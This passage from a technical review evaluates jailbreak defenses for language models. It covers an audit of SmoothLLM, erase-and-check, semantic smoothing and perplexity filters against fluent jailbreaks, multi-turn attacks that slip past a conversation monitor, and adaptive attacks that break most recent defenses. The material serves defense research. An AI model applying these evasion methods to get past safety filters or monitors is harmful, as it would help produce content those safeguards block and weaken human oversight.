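Robey and colleagues themselves expect stronger attacks. They call for "robust attacks" that randomized defenses can't stop with little computation, and suggest either making the added text meaningful or adding randomness to the search for it. An attack built either way could easily have a k above 24, and the formula would then give no guarantee against it.

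## Language-model defenses tested on fluent jailbreaks

Robey and colleagues expected attackers to replace random-looking suffixes with meaningful text, and many already do. A fluent jailbreak is ordinary prose that may put a forbidden request in a story, give the model a persona, or spread the request over several harmless-looking messages. It has no block of odd tokens to delete, and a few typos don't change what it means.

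### An audit of six defenses

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, a preprint from August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six defenses on prompts of this kind. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Five of the defenses act on a single prompt. Two of those, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, have guarantees. The other three have only test results:

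- Semantic smoothing rewrites the prompt in several ways and takes a vote.
- Self-denoised smoothing masks 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven such copies.
- The perplexity filter rejects improbable text.

Pratap and colleagues identified the assumption each defense relies on and, before looking at the data, predicted the results if fluent prompts violate it. For SmoothLLM, they predicted an attack success rate at least as high as without the defense. For erase-and-check, they predicted the same success rate however much of the prompt the defense erased, since no cut leaves a bare harmful request. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

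| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Semantic smoothing | Self-denoised | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 32 | 36 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 62.5 | 28 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 11.5 |

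The averages match both predictions. With erase-and-check, the mean jailbreak success rate was 13.16% whether the defense deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt. SmoothLLM raised the success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the typos it adds leave the story readable but make the text look less like the requests the model learned to refuse, though they didn't test this explanation.

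The sixth defense monitors whole conversations and is meant to raise an alarm before the harm occurs. Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 conversations that split the harmful goal over four turns, and 42.1% of them succeeded. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn prompt, complied 75.7% of the time. The monitor flagged 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations, so its alarms barely distinguished the two groups. But the published design doesn't specify how to combine evidence across turns, so this result applies to the rule Pratap and colleagues chose.

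### How much the audit shows

The attackers didn't know which defense they faced and didn't adjust their prompts, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes. A defense that can't stop old public prompts won't stop an attacker who designs new ones for it. The four models that refused everything may have seen similar prompts in training, and their 0% attack success rate doesn't show that they would withstand an adaptive attack.

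The defenses also had no room to improve on those four models. On Phi-4 and Granite, the average attack success rate was 40% with no defense, 43.5% with SmoothLLM, 31.5% with erase-and-check and 47.3% with semantic smoothing. Erase-and-check seems to have helped somewhat on these two weak models. Its average across all models hardly changed because attack success rose on three of the strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 0% to 11%.

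Erase-and-check can't cause that rise, because it either blocks a prompt or passes it unchanged to the model. Eleven successes out of 100 against none is also too large a gap for chance alone, so the implementation or the judging probably differed between the two conditions. The perplexity filter results have the same problem. The filter never flagged a prompt for high perplexity, yet the attack success rate on Gemma rose from 0% to 5%.

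These oddities make the increase on Phi-4 less certain. Its p-value is about 0.03, but Pratap and colleagues compared five defenses on each model and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. In ten independent tests on the two weak models, at least one result this extreme would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

Chen and colleagues found some independent evidence that noise can backfire. They tested Vicuna against an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliant answers. The undefended model refused 66% of the attacked requests. It refused only 16% when a defense swapped random tokens and then repaired the text, and 30% when the defense masked tokens instead. However, they identified refusals by searching for refusal phrases, so they may have counted some confused replies as jailbreaks.

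Pratap and colleagues also describe erase-and-check as sampling noisy copies and taking a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues' procedure does neither, and a single flag is enough to block the prompt. In 283 of the 1,800 erase-and-check runs, every shortened version counted as unsafe, yet Pratap and colleagues list 91 jailbreaks among these runs as misses. If "unsafe" means flagged by the filter, Kumar and colleagues' rule would have blocked all 283 prompts, and the jailbreak success rate would have been about 8% instead of 13%.

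An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labeled the replies, and three people checked a subset of its labels. Chao and colleagues had found an earlier version of Llama Guard unreliable as a judge, so differences of a few points between defenses in the audit mean little. The audit is still good evidence that none of these defenses reliably stops fluent prompts.

### Semantic smoothing

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, kept SmoothLLM's majority vote but rewrote each copy of the prompt instead of scrambling it, to avoid garbling the question. The rewrite may correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate, summarize, paraphrase or reformat. The model then answers every copy, a second model judges the replies, and the majority decides.

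The protected model does the rewriting itself, and a small network reads the prompt and chooses the type of rewrite. For jailbreaks, the trained network mostly chose summaries and reformatting, which can strip out a fictional setting, while for ordinary requests it mostly chose light corrections. With seven rewritten copies of the prompt, the defense needs 21 model calls, seven each for rewriting, answering and judging.

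Ji and colleagues tested it on 50 AdvBench requests. In the transfer test, they generated attacks against the undefended model and reused them on the defended one. In the direct test, they ran the attacks against the defended model. AutoDAN, one of the attacks, refines handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic search. The table gives attack success rates in percent, without and with the defense.

| Model | Attack | Transfer test | Direct test |
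|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | PAIR | 100 → 20 | 76 → 34 |
| Vicuna | AutoDAN | 100 → 26 | 90 → 42 |
| Llama 2 | PAIR | 86 → 24 | 16 → 2 |
| Llama 2 | AutoDAN | 76 → 0 | 36 → 18 |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 92 → 28 | 52 → 20 |

In the direct test, which is the more informative one, AutoDAN still succeeded on Vicuna 42% of the time. Ji and colleagues ran existing attacks on the defended system and called them adaptive, but they didn't design an attack around the rewriting. An attack that searched for wording that survives rewriting would probably succeed more often.

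The defense only slightly reduces Vicuna's performance on ordinary requests. In a test of instruction following, Vicuna met 44.2% of the requirements with the defense, 46.8% without it, and at most 29.2% with SmoothLLM. Llama 2's score fell further, from 44.7% to 31.1%. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) later published a version of the paper that covers more attacks, including handwritten prompts. They claim "strong robustness" in its abstract, whereas they claimed state-of-the-art results in the preprint.

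Pratap and colleagues found that semantic smoothing raised attack success on both weak models, though both increases could be due to chance. The public prompts they tested may be harder to disrupt than PAIR's, because PAIR stops at the first wording that works on one model, while people keep sharing a prompt only if it works for others too. Ji and colleagues also used much older models.

### Why rewriting gives no certificate

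The certificate for randomized smoothing depends on calculating how much the noisy copies of two images overlap. Nobody can make that calculation for a language model's rewrites, because changing one word of a prompt might leave the rewrites almost the same or alter all of them. The rewriting model is also a neural network that an attacker can target, a concern that *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises about defenses that use a second model to judge or paraphrase. In Ji and colleagues' defense, the attacker's text also influences which kind of rewrite the network chooses.

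Even a perfect rewriter, one that turned every wording of the same meaning into the same text, would not protect against a story that persuades the model to comply. The story is part of the prompt's meaning, so the rewriter would preserve it in every copy. It would guarantee only that all paraphrases of a prompt get the same vote.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theorem that covers both semantic smoothing and SmoothLLM. The theorem guarantees a high success rate for the defense if the model refuses rewritten copies of the prompt often enough. With ten copies and ties counted as refusals, a 95% success rate requires the model to refuse about 70% of copies. With 100 copies, about 58% is enough. But the attacker influences the refusal rate by choosing the prompt. Like k-instability, the condition assumes much of what the defender wants to prove.

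### Adaptive attacks on language-model defenses

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve recent defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rate rose from about 1% to above 95% for two defenses that emphasize the user's instructions in the prompt. The human participants succeeded in every scenario.

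Other studies found the same pattern in different kinds of defense. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks broke all eight defenses it tested for agents, which are models that use tools and read outside material. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes similar results for defenses that inspect or alter a model's internal activations. In one case, researchers reached a 100% attack success rate against both released models of a defense called Circuit Breakers.

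Chen and colleagues attacked Llama 3 behind a perplexity filter, using the same search budget for two kinds of attack. Attacks designed against the model and filter together succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 8% for attacks designed against the model alone.

Smoothing-based defenses did better in those tests. SmoothLLM kept 62% to 68% robust accuracy under Chen and colleagues' strongest attack, but they consider these figures, like those for random masking, loose upper bounds. Their attack also searches for suffixes, so it doesn't test fluent prompts. Ji and colleagues tested fluent prompts directly, and the attacks succeeded against SmoothLLM on Vicuna 48% to 78% of the time, depending on the attack and the type of character change.

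### Attacks outside the certified sets

None of these results contradicts a theorem. The erase-and-check guarantee covers a bare request with a suffix attached, so it doesn't apply to a request worked into a story. The defense then works only if the filter recognizes the story, or some opening part of it, as harmful.

If an attack survives all the typos SmoothLLM makes, SmoothLLM's formula guarantees only that the defense succeeds at least 0% of the time. This doesn't rule out a defense that makes the model less safe, so it is compatible with the result for Phi-4.

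The Shadow Attack on image classifiers also left the certified set, by making changes too large in ℓ2 distance. An image defender can try to certify a larger ℓ2 radius and measure how much accuracy is lost, but a larger token budget wouldn't help much against a story that shares almost no words with the bare request.

### Sets of changes in meaning

A useful certificate against fluent jailbreaks needs a set of prompt changes that includes those attackers make, never alters the correct answer, and is defined precisely enough for a proof. Each existing proposal lacks at least one of these properties.

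The most obvious set of inputs to test is paraphrases. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a language model rewords a text many times, and a second model discards rewordings that changed the meaning. A safety classifier counts as robust if it gives every remaining version the same score. This is a sensible test, but the set depends on the second model's judgment, and testing a sample of paraphrases proves nothing about the others. The test also doesn't cover jailbreaks that add a story, since those aren't paraphrases of the bare request.

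Another approach defines the set by position in embedding space. *NLP Verification* (2024) examines proofs that a classifier gives one label to a whole region around a sentence and its rewordings. It's hard to tell which sentences correspond to points in that region, a problem the paper calls the embedding gap. The boxes that Kezins and colleagues drew around toxic texts had the same problem. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes a similar guarantee for conversations, based on the worst next message within a distance ε and the conversation's distance from an unsafe state. The guarantee is useful only if those distances reflect harm, and an attacker has no reason to stay within ε.

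*Lumos* (2025) replaces the set with a probability distribution. For example, a tester can specify three-turn conversations that move at random between related harmful questions and certify how often the model refuses throughout. This covers meaning, but it bounds the average failure rate, not the worst case. A 99.9% certificate is still correct if one conversation in 1,000 gets through, and an attacker who finds that conversation can reuse it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the chance of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt, so it doesn't cover changes to the prompt.

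Erase-and-check can already defend against one set of attacks that includes some fluent ones. Suppose an attacker keeps the harmful request word for word and writes any amount of text before and after it. The request is then one unbroken stretch of the prompt, so a defender who runs the filter on every stretch will find it. The guarantee holds whatever the added text means. But the prompts in the audit averaged about 400 tokens, and a text of that length has 80,200 stretches. The filter would need an extremely low error rate to let ordinary prompts of that length through. An attacker could also still escape by rewording the request.

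Chen and colleagues derive a limit on any budget that simply counts token edits. If a request's harmful meaning depends on two tokens, such as an action and its target, no detector that follows the meaning can be robust to more than one edit. Noise that treats every token alike also hides those two tokens as often as it hides filler. They call for distances based on meaning and for noise that depends on the text, but say that certifying such noise is still an open problem.

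### What defenders of token certificates answer

Kumarappan and Mehrotra accept that PAIR prompts work through meaning, but say a defender can compensate with a larger k or ε. That works for prompts that weaken gradually. But if 80% of the copies of a prompt remain jailbroken, the formula guarantees at most a 20% chance of disrupting each copy, and a majority vote over ten copies then stops the attack only about 3% of the time.

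Kumar and colleagues present erase-and-check as a first step toward verifiable safety, and its guarantee covers some fluent text. A short suffix in ordinary English would pass a perplexity filter and might still work after SmoothLLM's random character changes, but erase-and-check catches the attack if its safety filter recognizes the request alone as harmful.

Pratap and colleagues see a practical advantage in defenses with a stated guarantee, even though those defenses did no better in their tests. An operator can read the condition under which the guarantee holds and check before deployment whether the expected attacks meet it. For semantic smoothing, the researchers had to infer the condition from the defense's design.
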